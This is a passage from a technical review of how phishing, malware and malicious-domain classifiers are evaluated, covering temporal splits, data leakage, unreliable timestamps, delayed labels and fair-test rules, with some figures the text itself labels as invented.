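Performance falls steeply in every version, but the size of the fall varies between experiments, and the exact figures need some caution. The paper also reports the same three test scores for models trained on a different dataset, ISCX-URL-2016, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. A separate experiment with three moving time windows gave later AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.53, close to chance.

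Tsai and colleagues conclude that results can be misleading under k-fold cross-validation, which repeats a random split so that every item is used once for validation. They recommend a separate test set from another source or another period. These two kinds of test set measure different things, because a new source can differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to time.

### The date as a hidden clue

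Sometimes the malicious and benign items come from different periods. A classifier can then separate them partly by age, since anything that changed on the web in between becomes evidence of maliciousness.

The share of phishing URLs that use https rose from 1.3% in 2015 to 37.9% in 2018. Suppose a researcher combines phishing URLs from 2015 with benign URLs from 2018, and assume for illustration that 80% of the benign URLs use https. A rule that flags every URL without https has a recall of 98.7% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is (recall + 1 − FPR)/2, which is 0.89 here. On phishing URLs from 2018, recall falls to 62.1% and AUC to 0.71. A random split cannot expose this problem, because the training and validation sets have the same three-year gap between the classes. A time split exposes it only if both classes cover the same dates.

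Arp and colleagues treat this as spurious correlation and advise against mixing data from incompatible sources. The source of the data can hint at the label, just as the date can. All the malicious logs that Berlin and colleagues had came from a sandbox, while most of their benign logs came from four office computers, so a classifier could have scored well by recognising the sandbox. They therefore built artificial test items by merging each sandbox malware log with an office log, so that each item contained traces of both environments. They also deleted features that were common in harmless sandbox runs but that their model counted as signs of malware.

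*Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?* (Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom, 2024) shows how large a difference a random split can hide. The study uses the 20 features that two public phishing datasets share, such as URL length and the number of dots.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | First dataset | 92% |
| Second dataset | Second dataset | 93% |
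| First dataset | Second dataset | 51% |
| Second dataset | First dataset | 59% |
| Both | Both | 91% |

The second dataset has equal numbers of phishing and benign URLs, so 51% is about what guessing would achieve. The experiment compares sources and contains no dates, so it is not evidence of temporal drift. Some of the drop may come from features that the two teams recorded differently, since the share of URLs marked as indexed by Google differed widely between the datasets. A model trained on either dataset alone did badly on the other, but pooling the two and splitting at random brought accuracy back to 91%. Pooling several years can hide differences between the years in the same way.

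### Early stopping and tuning

Researchers also use validation data to make decisions, and a random validation set can lead them to a model that performs poorly on later data. In early stopping, for example, they measure a neural network's validation loss after each pass over the training set and stop training when the loss no longer falls.

A network can learn both lasting patterns, such as a bank's name in a subdomain of an unrelated site, and strings that belong to one campaign. The campaign's strings are mostly useless on validation data from a later period, so the validation loss stops falling once the network is mostly memorising them. A random validation set contains the same strings, so the loss keeps falling and training continues. Choosing the vocabulary size, the depth of a decision tree or the penalty on large weights involves the same choice between memorising and generalising.

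Suppose tuning produces two candidates, and B has memorised more than A. The figures are again invented.

| | Seen campaigns | New campaigns | AUC at q = 0.95 | AUC at q = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.978 | 0.822 |
| Model B | 0.996 | 0.700 | 0.981 | 0.789 |

B is better by 0.003 on the random validation set but worse by 0.033 on later data. At q = 0.95, a gain on seen campaigns outweighs a loss up to 19 times as large on new ones.

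The results of Tsai and colleagues do not establish how often real tuning makes this trade. Berlin and colleagues took a precaution against it. They used random cross-validation to choose the strength of their penalty, but picked the simplest model whose loss was within one standard error of the lowest, because they expected live conditions to differ from the test.

Reusing test data to choose a model causes a different error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that choosing among model configurations by their test scores inflated AUC by 0.040 on average across 2,047 general-purpose tabular datasets, and that early stopping on test data inflated it by 0.008. Most of this inflation came from luck, which fades roughly as 1/√n for n rows. The gain from picking the luckiest random seed was gone by 5,000 rows. A dataset of a million URLs is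 therefore fairly safe from this error, but its size doesn't protect it from short-lived cues, because extra URLs from the same months mostly add examples of the same campaigns.

### Removing later data and look-alikes

Dalton and colleagues tried to deal with both leaks in PhreshPhish. They first split the pages by date, so that every test page is newer than every training page. This prevents the model from learning about later campaigns, but a kit that stays in use past the cut-off can still put near-identical pages on both sides. Because they rarely know which kit produced a page, they compare the pages directly. They convert each page's HTML into a list of tf-idf weights and drop any test page whose list is within a set distance of any training page's. Comparing every pair would take too long, so they use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar pages into the same bucket and limits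 the search to likely matches.

Dalton and colleagues collected both classes over the same 17 months, which also reduces the risk that age reveals the label. But they do not report how the same models score on a random split, so their results don't show how large the gap between random and time-ordered testing is, or how much of it each step removes. Dropping look-alikes also gives the test set a lower q than live traffic, because some old kits remain in use. The resulting test set is better for measuring performance on new campaigns, but it somewhat underestimates overall performance.

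### Whether later data are simply harder

A lower score on later data doesn't prove the model is out of date. The later items might be harder for any model, perhaps because their labels are noisier. Yao and colleagues tested this explanation with what they call a mixed split. They compared a model trained only on earlier data with one trained on data from all periods, using the same later test items for both. If the later items were just harder, the second model should do no better.

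| Task | Trained on earlier data | Trained on all periods |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photos | 82.0% | 94.6% |
| Land use from satellite images | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 0.729 | 0.910 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Topic of a news headline | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Subject of a preprint from its title | 45.9% | 52.1% |

Scores improved on five of the six tasks, so difficulty alone does not explain their lower scores on later data. Readmission scores got worse, although Yao and colleagues say the gap is present in all tasks. None of the tasks involves security, and the benchmark includes only datasets with a substantial drop, so it can't show how common such drops are. A mixed split of phishing data would also need a filter for near-duplicates, because otherwise the model trained on it might improve just by having seen copies of the test pages.

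*Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues, 2022) allows a rough version of the same check. It contains sandbox reports on 48,976 malicious files from ten families, and the model's task is to name the family, not to separate malware from harmless software. With a random split, a model that used only static features reached an accuracy well above 95%. When it was trained on files from before August 2019 and tested on later ones, its accuracy was at best about 63%.

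The later files make up 23% of the collection. Even if the model in the random split had classified every earlier file correctly, it would have needed at least 79% accuracy on the later ones to reach 95% overall. So the model could learn to classify the later files when some of them were in its training set.

Most of the drop in performance came from two families. The time-split model recognised 2.4% of the later Emotet files and 36% of the Qakbot files, compared with 99.7% for Swisyn. It was trained on thousands of older Emotet files, but Emotet's static features had since changed. A second model that also used sandbox behaviour scored 94.5% on the same later files and 86.5% on the Emotet files among them.

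### Why random splits persist

Random splits remain common in work on URLs. Patil and colleagues used one in 2025 and called the evaluation "unbiased". Their split was stratified, so the training and test sets had the same share of malicious URLs, and it does give an unbiased estimate for that Kaggle collection. However, their domain age feature is somewhat suspect. It counts the days since registration, so if someone looked it up long after a URL was reported, it would partly measure the age of the record. Mia and colleagues also split 70:30. Wehr's 2024 George Washington University thesis, *Machine Learning for Malicious URL Classification*, found that every study within its scope had used that ratio without regard to date. Le and colleagues had already used time-ordered testing in 2018, sorting their URLs by date to avoid what they called "look-ahead" bias.

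Researchers have reasonable grounds for using random splits. Many public datasets have no dates, so their users cannot split by time. A random split also measures how well a model fits known threats, and a model that fails this test has not learned even the campaigns it was trained on. Known threats are a large part of what a filter must catch. If a company retrains its filter every night, most of the next day's phishing may come from campaigns already in the training data. In that case, a random-split score may be close to the next day's result, provided that benign traffic is stable.

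Random splits can also inflate scores only slightly. Roth compared random with time-ordered testing on 129 datasets that have a time column. On the 14 with verified timestamps, random cross-validation overstated AUC by 0.023 on average, and on the others the effect was near zero. Wehr built a dated collection of 2.29 million URLs and found that the URLs changed over time but any loss of performance was negligible.

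## Time splits, sliding windows and the rules of a fair test

A random split may overstate a classifier's later performance by a lot or by almost nothing, and the only way to find out for a given dataset is to test in time order. Researchers do this in four main ways, some of which measure how quickly a model gets worse without updates, while others measure how well it keeps up with regular retraining.

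### Four protocols

| Protocol | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Single time split | Choose a cut-off date. Train on items first seen before it, freeze the model, and test on later items, ideally month by month. | How does a frozen model age? |
| Forward chaining | Train on all data up to the end of one year and test on each later year separately. Add a year to the training data and repeat. | How does a frozen model age, and does the answer depend on when it was frozen? |
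| Sliding window | Train on a fixed span, such as 12 months, and test on the next span. Move both forward and repeat. | How well does a retrained model keep up if it drops old data? |
| Expanding window | Do the same, but keep all earlier data in the training set. | How well does a retrained model keep up if it keeps old data? |

Saxe, Harang and colleagues (2018) ran an early single time split on web pages in *A Deep Learning Approach to Fast, Format-Agnostic Detection of Malicious Web Content*. They collected HTML files that reached VirusTotal in the first ten months of 2017, trained a network on files first seen before a cut-off, and tested it on files from the next two months. The network caught 97.2% of the malicious files at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two months is too short to show ageing. About 40% of the malicious files were tagged as one malware family, Ramnit, so many test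 files probably resembled training files.

In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) examined both questions using the same 259,230 Android apps. They trained two detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them, without updating them, on each month from 2015 to 2018. They then repeated the test with an expanding window, adding each month's apps to the training set before testing on the next month. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) instead update their detector on a sliding window of the newest apps, so that it concentrates on recent changes.

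Neither kind of window is always better. An expanding window keeps outdated cues, such as the .tk ending in phishing addresses, while a sliding window drops old attacks that may come back. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that industry partners still see old Android malware circulating years after it first appeared.

### A grid of training years and test years

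Forward chaining produces a grid of scores. The AUCs below are invented.

| Trained on data up to the end of | Tested on 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2022 | – | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 2023 | – | – | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 0.97 |

On the diagonal, the test items are a random sample held back from the last training year. These scores (0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97) barely change and are close to what a random validation split would give.

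Each row follows one frozen model. The 2021 model's score falls from 0.98 to 0.80 in three years. The cells just to the right of the diagonal (0.93, 0.94 and 0.91) are the scores of a model retrained every January. A single time split fills in one row of the grid, and an expanding window with yearly steps fills in only the cells beside the diagonal.

Each column holds the test items fixed and changes the model. In the 2024 column, scores rise from 0.80 to 0.97 as the training data become more recent, so the difficulty of that year alone can't explain the earlier models' lower scores. But the later models were also trained on more data. To separate the effect of recency from that of quantity, a researcher can train every model on the same number of items, or on one year each, which turns the cells beside the diagonal into a sliding-window test.

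The cells below the diagonal would test a model on years before the end of its training data. Kan and colleagues note that an antivirus company might want such a test to check that a model trained on new threats still catches old ones. The test does not measure how well the model will detect next year's threats.

### Three rules for a fair test

The first version of *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) set out three rules for dividing a dataset. Earlier researchers had proposed only the rule on time order.

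In a fair test, every training item is older than every test item. This prevents temporal snooping, in which a classifier trains on information from the future.

In a fair test, the malicious and benign items in each test period come from the same time window. Otherwise, a classifier can use age as a clue to the label, even if every training item predates every test item.

Mismatched windows don't always raise scores. In the 2018 experiments, they raised one detector's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77, but on the larger 2024 dataset they lowered the same detector's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30. The length of the test period also matters. If it lasts a year, most of the malware can come from January and most of the benign apps from December without technically breaking the rule.

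**The class ratio in the test matches deployment.** A test set with too much malware inflates precision, and therefore F1. Researchers can still tune the ratio in the training data. The right test ratio depends on the setting. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates for Android ranging from 6% to 19% malware and used 10%, whereas phishing makes up a far smaller share of ordinary browsing.

The real ratio of malicious to benign files is sometimes unknown. Kan and colleagues found no reliable estimate for Windows programs or PDF files, so they kept the proportions of the existing datasets. Reporting results for a range of ratios is more cautious. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) starts from a test set that is half malware and repeats its main measurements at lower ratios, including one malicious file to 55 benign ones. It also evaluates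 one random split of the same files, which every time-ordered study could do with little extra work.

### Area under time

A month-by-month test produces a whole series of scores. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise it in one number, the area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is any metric, such as F1, f(x_k) is its value in test period k, and N is the number of periods. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then averages the results. Suppose F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four periods. The pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the mean of these is 0.70.

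The ordinary mean of these four scores is also 0.70. The AUT gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others, so it differs from the mean when either of their scores is unusual. For scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the AUT is 0.65 and the mean is 0.675.

A model that scored 0.70 in every period would have the same AUT as the one that fell from 0.9 to 0.5, or one that rose from 0.5 to 0.9, so the AUT works best beside the monthly curve. It also depends on how long the test runs. The linear detector of Kan and colleagues had an AUT of 0.61 over the first 24 months and 0.50 over all 48. Retraining it every month on all the data so far raised the 48-month figure to 0.79. An AUT therefore means little unless the protocol and the test length are stated with it.

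Each monthly score should cover that month only. Some researchers plot cumulative scores, which pool all the test data so far and smooth out the curve. For example, if recall in four successive periods were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, with equal numbers of malicious items in each, cumulative recall would be 0.90, 0.85, 0.77 and 0.70. The final score would be 0.70 even though the detector missed half of the malicious items in the last period.

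### Near and far test years

In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler way to show ageing in one table. They used ten years of traffic from Kyoto University's network of honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. Their models learn without labels what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. The team trained them on data from 2006 to 2010 and reported the average AUC separately for held-back data from those years, for nearer years and for farther years.

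| Model | 2006–2010 (held back) | 2011–2013 (near) | 2014–2015 (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, a neural network | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Small transformer | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

Someone who saw only the first column would choose a model with an AUC of 0.93, with no warning of the later results. In the far years the scores are below 0.5, so the models tended to rate attacks as more normal than normal traffic. Dragoi and colleagues also found that attacks in those years resembled the normal traffic of the training years.

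Averaging scores over several years hides when performance fell. The transformer got slowly worse at recognising normal traffic, then failed abruptly just before the far years began. It also did slightly better on the near years than on held-back data, because some attacks in the training years were hard for it to detect. A small gap between the held-back and near-year scores in the first two columns is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep performing well in later years.

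Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to Android malware in *LAMDA*. They trained on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year, and tested on 2016–2017 as the near years and 2018–2025 as the far years. The best model's F1 was 0.97 on the held-back months, 0.59 on the near years and 0.47 on the far years. The team aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, against the rule on class ratios, so that the models could learn from many malware families. But malware was scarce in 2017 and from 2023 to 2025, which in itself lowers F1. Scarcity cannot explain the whole drop, because the share of malware the model missed, which does not depend on the class ratio, rose from 2% to 51% and then 64%.

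The column labels need checking before comparing two such tables. For an older dataset, Haque and colleagues trained on 2012 data and used 2013 data for the first column, under the same heading. That column is already a test on a later year, so the gap beside it looks smaller than it would with held-back data from 2012.

### Windows, test periods and gaps

Long test periods hide sudden changes, and short ones contain few items. Kan and colleagues had more than 1,000 apps in most months, about 10% of them malware. With 100 malicious apps and a true recall of 70%, the standard error of the measured recall is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, so an eight-point change between two months could be chance. The 900 benign apps are too few to check an FPR of 0.1%, because that rate corresponds to less than one false alarm. Pendlebury and colleagues attribute part of the drop at the end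 of their 2018 curves to small monthly samples.

The length of the test period can change which model scores best. With two years of test data, Pendlebury and colleagues concluded that a neural network's performance declined less over time than the linear detector's. With four years, Kan and colleagues found the two about equal, with AUTs of 0.49 and 0.50. The network scored higher in the second year (0.55 to 0.51), and the linear model scored higher in the third (0.39 to 0.35). Chow and colleagues use the term "temporal luck" for a good score that depends on where the data was split. Forward chaining protects against it, because a lucky split affects only one row of the results.

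Pendlebury and colleagues recommend a test span longer than the training span for measuring long-term ageing. A short test may miss slow change. Kan and colleagues found a PDF malware detector stable over ten weeks, but warn that drift may take longer to appear.

Tuning needs its own period before the test period. Kan and colleagues tuned the class ratio on the last four months of the training year, then trained on the full year with the chosen ratio. *More Is Never Less* (2026) trains Android detectors on apps from 2021, validates them on the first half of 2022, and reports results from July 2022 onward.

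Some researchers also leave a gap between the training and test periods. The Windows malware experiments in *LFreeDA* (2025) use malware from March to May 2024 as the starting data and skip June to separate the two periods clearly. A gap keeps short campaigns from putting near-identical items on both sides of the cut-off. It also removes the easiest part of the test, since the first weeks after training usually resemble the training data most. A one-month gap is realistic for a company that needs a month to label data and train and release a model, but a six-month gap would leave out the period when that company's customers are best protected.

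### Unreliable dates

All these protocols sort items by date, and each kind of date has its own faults.

| Date | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compile or build date | When a developer built the file | Malware authors can change it, and some build tools overwrite it |
| Upload date | When an app appeared on a market | It differs between markets, and URLs have none |
| First-seen date | When the item reached VirusTotal | It can be months late |

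Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, compared the compile dates of 2.9 million Windows programs with their first-seen dates. Malware authors are known to backdate files, but the two dates disagreed about as often for benign programs. One innocent cause is the reproducible build, in which developers replace the date with a fixed marker so that the same code always produces an identical file. Raff and Kapoor then trained models to estimate the first-seen date from a file's contents. The errors spanned a substantial part of the dataset's collection period, and no model could order the files usefully by date. Models could, however, pick out clearly implausible compile dates.

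When a dataset is split by first-seen date, every item in the training set existed before the cut-off, so nothing from the future leaks in. But the test set may contain old items submitted late, which are easy to classify for a model trained on related items. Compile dates can cause a more damaging error, because a new file with a backdated compile date ends up in the training set.

First-seen dates are also a poor guide to when apps entered a market. Chow and colleagues compared VirusTotal's first-seen dates with the upload dates of 430,000 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. They scored the monthly overlap on a scale from 0, meaning no overlap, to 1, meaning both dates put the same apps in each month. The yearly averages were between 0.13 and 0.23. They recommend upload dates for modeling a market. URLs have no upload record, so the first-seen date is usually the best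 one available, and a monthly URL curve contains an unknown amount of dating error.

Even accurate build dates can be misleading. Chow and colleagues rebuilt an Android dataset covering 2014–2018 twice using the same method, once from the apps that the AndroZoo archive held in 2019 and once from those it held in 2025. In the 2025 version, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. Old malware had reached the archive late, so malware appeared to have changed less over the same years.

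Kan and colleagues used build dates and found that they matched the first-seen dates in a check of 25,000 apps. Chow and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, now call build dates unreliable, in part because Android's development tools have removed them by default since 2016. Kan and colleagues advise researchers to at least discard impossible dates, such as those in the future.

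### Changes in collection that look like drift

A curve can also fall because the researchers, or the service that supplied their data, began collecting different things. The 2018 edition of EMBER, a Windows malware dataset, was designed to include more elusive malware. When Kan and colleagues trained a model on data from early 2017 and tested it on the following months, its F1 and recall dropped at the start of 2018. Some of that drop may be real drift, but the dataset edition changed at the same time.

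In the Kyoto data, DNS lookups, which turn domain names into addresses, jumped from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014, the first of the far years. Dragoi and colleagues consider this one likely cause of the poor scores. The jump could come from new behaviour on the network or from a change in what the honeypots recorded, and the scores would look the same in either case.

Two teams could study the same years of Android malware, follow all three rules, and still disagree about how much it had changed. Chow and colleagues compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that both follow the rules and cover 2014–2018. Five detectors all had higher F1 scores on APIGraph. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced those of the training year, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. The datasets used different kinds of dates and came from different markets. APIGraph also required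 15 antivirus detections before counting an app as malware, against four for Transcendent, and malware that 15 products recognise may be easier to detect.

The grid of training and test years cannot separate these causes. If a new data source arrives in 2023, older models do badly on 2023 and models trained on 2023 do well, as they would after real drift. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping sources and labeling thresholds constant and publishing monthly item counts for each class from each source. Chow and colleagues surveyed existing Android malware datasets and found that 95% broke at least three of their recommendations on dates, sampling and evaluation.

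## Labels that arrive late

Researchers rarely record when the label of each item in a dated collection became available. Suppose a file reaches VirusTotal in March, passes every vendor's scan, and collects 12 detections in April. A researcher who downloads the verdicts a year later finds a malicious file first seen in March. If the training cut-off is the end of March, the file's date qualifies it for the training set, but the classifier then learns from a verdict that no vendor had reached by then.

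Most labeling rules count a file as benign if no vendor flags it. A model trained at the end of March would therefore have learned to associate this file's features with benign files, which is worse than having no label for it.

### How vendors' verdicts settle

Labels can take a month or more to mature. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian et al., 2015) cites an industry report in which 66% of malware was detected within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. In the paper's own data, 29.6% of the files that VirusTotal scanned more than once gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost five or more. Vendors prefer a missed threat to a false alarm, so most corrections change a label from benign to malicious.

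Newer measurements show a smaller rise. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,500 recent malware samples for 90 days. The average share of scanning engines that flagged a sample rose from about 64% on the first day to almost 69% within 30 days, then stayed flat. Security researchers had already recognised these files as malware when they shared them, so the study probably missed part of the early rise.

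Some of the delay is queueing. *ADAPT* notes that sandboxes cannot keep up with the number of files submitted each day.

Antivirus verdicts on a file can keep changing after a month. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for more than a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines. Every engine kept the same verdict from day 50 to the end for only 9.37% of the files. More than half of the changes were reversed the next day. Requiring several engines to agree gives a much steadier label, which is a good reason to use a threshold. Of the 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 104 relied on a single snapshot of the verdicts, and the few that waited did so for anywhere from ten days to more than two years.

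### Three ways to measure one detector

Miller and colleagues measured how much mature labels inflate a test score. They used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, about 1% of all submissions in that period. Their detector was a logistic regression on features from the files and from sandbox runs. They trained a first model on the 2012 data, then from January 2013 retrained it every week and tested it on the following week's files.

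For the mature labels, VirusTotal rescanned the files in February and March 2015, at least eight months after the last submission. Files that already had ten or more detections were not rescanned. A file counted as malicious if at least four of 32 vendors flagged it. All three methods below score the detector against these mature labels and differ only in what the detector trains on.

| Method | Training files | Training labels | Detection at 0.5% FPR | Detection at 1% FPR |
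|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Random | Mature | About 92% | 92% |
| Time-ordered files | Earlier than the test files | Mature | 91% | 92% |
| Time-ordered files and labels | Earlier than the test files | Known at the time of training | 72% | 76% |

At a 0.5% false positive rate (FPR), cross-validation inflated detection by 20 percentage points. Ordering the files by time but using mature labels still inflated it by 19, so a researcher who followed the usual advice on time splits would have reported 91% detection for a detector that caught 72% with the labels available at the time. At 1% FPR, ordering the files removed none of the inflation.

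Weekly retraining probably explains why the order of the files mattered so little. A model at most a week old has had little time to become outdated, but it depends heavily on correct labels for the newest files. The result is compatible with the steep declines of models frozen for years, whose training data lack whole families of later malware.

The bottom row of the table may be too pessimistic, because VirusTotal scanned a file only when somebody submitted it. If a file looked benign in week 1 and malicious in week 10, with no scan in between, the experiment still used the benign verdict in week 5, when a company could have rescanned the file. To imitate more frequent rescans, Miller and colleagues repeated the test and revealed each file's mature label at a fixed interval after its first submission.

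| Mature labels available | Detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Never (only verdicts from the time) | 76% |
| After four weeks | 80% |
| After one week | 84% |
| Immediately | 92% |

Even with a delay of one week, half of the 16-point gap remains. Miller and colleagues call the one-week and one-month figures upper bounds on what rescanning could achieve, since some malware goes undetected for longer than that. Expert reviewers could close most of the gap, though the study used simulated reviewers.

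The exact size of the inflation is specific to one linear model and to Windows malware that is now more than a decade old. The mature labels also come from vendors, so a threat that nearly all of them still missed in 2015 is labeled benign throughout. The mechanism should still apply to any detector trained on verdicts that improve over time.

### Tests with a delay built in

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a paper on data streams, uses Δ for the label delay, so an item that arrives at time t gets its label at t + Δ. The standard test-then-train procedure sets Δ to zero, so the model scores each item and then immediately trains on its label. With a delay, the evaluation still uses the prediction made on arrival, but the model trains on the item only after Δ has passed. If Δ is four weeks, a model retrained on 29 June can use labels only for items that arrived by 1 June.

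This procedure leaves items whose labels have not settled out of the training data, whereas Miller and colleagues kept them in with provisional labels. Leaving them out avoids training on false "benign" labels but also excludes the newest examples, including those that vendors labeled correctly on the first day.

Several papers on malware detection account for delayed labels. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) simulated labels that reach an Android detector N days late, and cites a measurement in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most threats. *ActDroid* (2024) found that modeling choices made without a delay can be misleading once the test includes one. *SEED* (2026) repeatedly trains its detector on a store of old examples. New samples wait 1, 3 or 11 months before entering the store, because the detector would train on any wrong label there many times.

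Nobody seems to have repeated the full three-way comparison on URLs, so the size of the inflation for URL classifiers is unknown. But there is good evidence on how URL verdicts change.

### Verdicts on URLs

*A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (Choo, Nabeel and colleagues, 2022) compared scanners' daily verdicts with URLs that people had checked by hand. Scanners often did poorly when a URL first appeared. The five best scanners reached their highest F1 around the fifth day, much sooner than the 30 days that Haq and colleagues found for files. But most malicious URLs last only a few days or hours, so many pages are gone by the time the verdicts are at their best.

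Checking URLs by hand does not solve this. Five experts tried to label 3,800 URLs and could settle only 773. For the rest, either the URL showed no clear sign or two experts disagreed on the label.

The brand a phishing page imitates can also affect how quickly it is labeled. For *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues put up 36 harmless copies of login pages on newly registered domains in spring 2019. Half imitated PayPal and half the IRS, the US tax agency. At least ten vendors flagged every PayPal page in the first week. None of the 68 vendors flagged an IRS page until the team sent the pages to individual vendors directly. After two weeks, the best vendors had flagged 26 of the 36 pages.

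Peng and colleagues suspect that vendors' models had seen far more fake PayPal pages than fake pages for the other brand. Two brands are too few to establish that, but if it holds in general, labels come latest for brands that phishers have only just started to imitate, as USPS would have been in 2023, before which fake USPS domains were rare. The newest part of a training set would then contain wrong labels for the pages that had changed.

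VirusTotal added a further delay because its database showed the result of a first scan only after somebody requested a second. The team submitted two control pages once each, and four weeks later the database still listed no detections for either, although visits from scanners suggest that some vendors had flagged the PayPal page. A researcher who scans each URL once and looks up the verdict later therefore never gets the mature label.

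The two-month rule of Schvartzman and colleagues drops URLs first seen shortly before the data were collected, which keeps many undetected threats out of the benign class. The training labels still use information that was unavailable at the time, because the training URLs date from before September 2022 but their verdicts had months to mature before the dataset was assembled. A company training a model on 1 September 2022 would have had much poorer labels for URLs from that July and August.

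For a frozen model, mature labels should raise scores most in the first test months, when campaigns from the end of the training period are still active. The decline would then look steeper than a real user would have experienced. This argument is untested, but it could be tested by saving the verdicts as they stood at the cut-off.

### Pages that vanish before anyone saves them

A URL can be correctly labeled as phishing but crawled too late to capture the phishing page. By the time a crawler visits a URL from a phishing feed, the hosting company may have replaced the page with a takedown notice. Cloaking can also hide the fake page from the crawler. In either case, the dataset contains an error page or a harmless page labeled as phishing.

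Dalton and colleagues visited URLs within minutes of each report to avoid this, and ran the same cleaning procedure on two older public datasets. A program first removed pages that had no HTML or had titles such as "404 Not Found". A person then spent about an hour on each dataset, judging one typical page from each large group of similar pages and applying the decision to that page's close neighbours.

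| Phishing samples | Aljofey dataset | Crawling2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 27,280 | 26,687 |
| Removed: no HTML | 1,843 | 1,427 |
| Removed: bad title | 12,715 | 6,322 |
| Removed after inspection | 3,324 | 3,945 |
| Share removed | 65.5% | 43.8% |

An hour of inspection covers only the largest groups. Dalton and colleagues estimate that complete cleaning would leave about 3,200 and 8,400 phishing samples in the two older datasets. They were promoting a rival dataset, and its own 1% removal rate is not very informative because it had already been through the same procedure. But more than half of the removals in each older dataset were for bad titles, which anyone can check.

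These errors affect phishing samples more often than benign ones. In Crawling2024, 24% of the phishing samples had bad titles, compared with 2% of the benign ones. A classifier could therefore score quite well on a random split by treating "not found" as a sign of phishing, since the same error pages appear in both the training and test sets. The cue is useless in practice because live phishing pages don't show an error message. The classifier's recall would then drop on a newer, more carefully collected dataset even if phishing had not changed.

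### Domains whose status changes

A label can also be right on one date and wrong on another because the thing it describes has changed. A domain can lapse, be sold or be hijacked, but a malware file's contents never change, so it keeps its label.

*DomainDynamics* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) gives an example of a wrong label in each direction. One domain had been used in attacks, then changed owners, and no longer had any DNS records. It could not harm anybody, but some VirusTotal engines still labeled it malicious. Another domain had offered a legitimate service until its registration lapsed and an attacker registered it. Most engines rated it clean while it was being used for attacks.

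Waiting for labels to mature helps correct verdicts that were wrong from the start, but it can introduce errors when a domain's behavior changes. If the second domain's label is eventually changed to malicious, a dataset that attaches the new label to the first-seen date will mislabel years of legitimate use. Malicious labels can also persist after the harmful content is gone. Peng and colleagues replaced their fake login pages with blank ones in the third week, and the number of malicious verdicts did not drop. One vendor, Avira, switched all its verdicts to benign, then switched them back at the next scan.

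When a domain is re-registered, its address stays the same but its correct label can change, which is a change in P(y|x). A classifier that reads only the address cannot label such a domain correctly both before and after the change. It would need outside information, such as the date of the latest registration.

Chiba and colleagues therefore label each domain separately for each date. A domain is malicious on a given date if somebody uses it in an attack within the next N days. For example, if N is 30 and a phishing page went up on a domain on 30 January 2024, the domain's records from January count as malicious and earlier ones as non-malicious. The features for each date come only from registration, DNS and certificate records that already existed on that date.

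The new system was trained on data up to March 2023 and tested on the next six months, and a detection counted only if it came before the attack. With N set to 7, the system caught 82.6% of the malicious domains at an FPR of 0.41%. DomainProfiler, an older system rebuilt for comparison, caught 8.1%. Older evaluations also counted domains flagged after the attack was over, which makes detection much easier. The new system's FPR is probably optimistic, because the benign test domains all came from the 10,000 most popular sites and had stayed there for 18 months.

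The scores depend heavily on N. Raising it from 7 to 90 days increased detection to 98.2%, because an early warning had more time to prove correct, but also raised the FPR to 3.5%.

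## What AUC shows and what it hides

A detection rate means little without its false positive rate (FPR), because a filter can catch every attack by flagging everything. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so researchers can report it without choosing an FPR. But a filter in use runs at a single threshold, strict enough to keep the FPR very low. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021), malware products usually need an FPR of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less.

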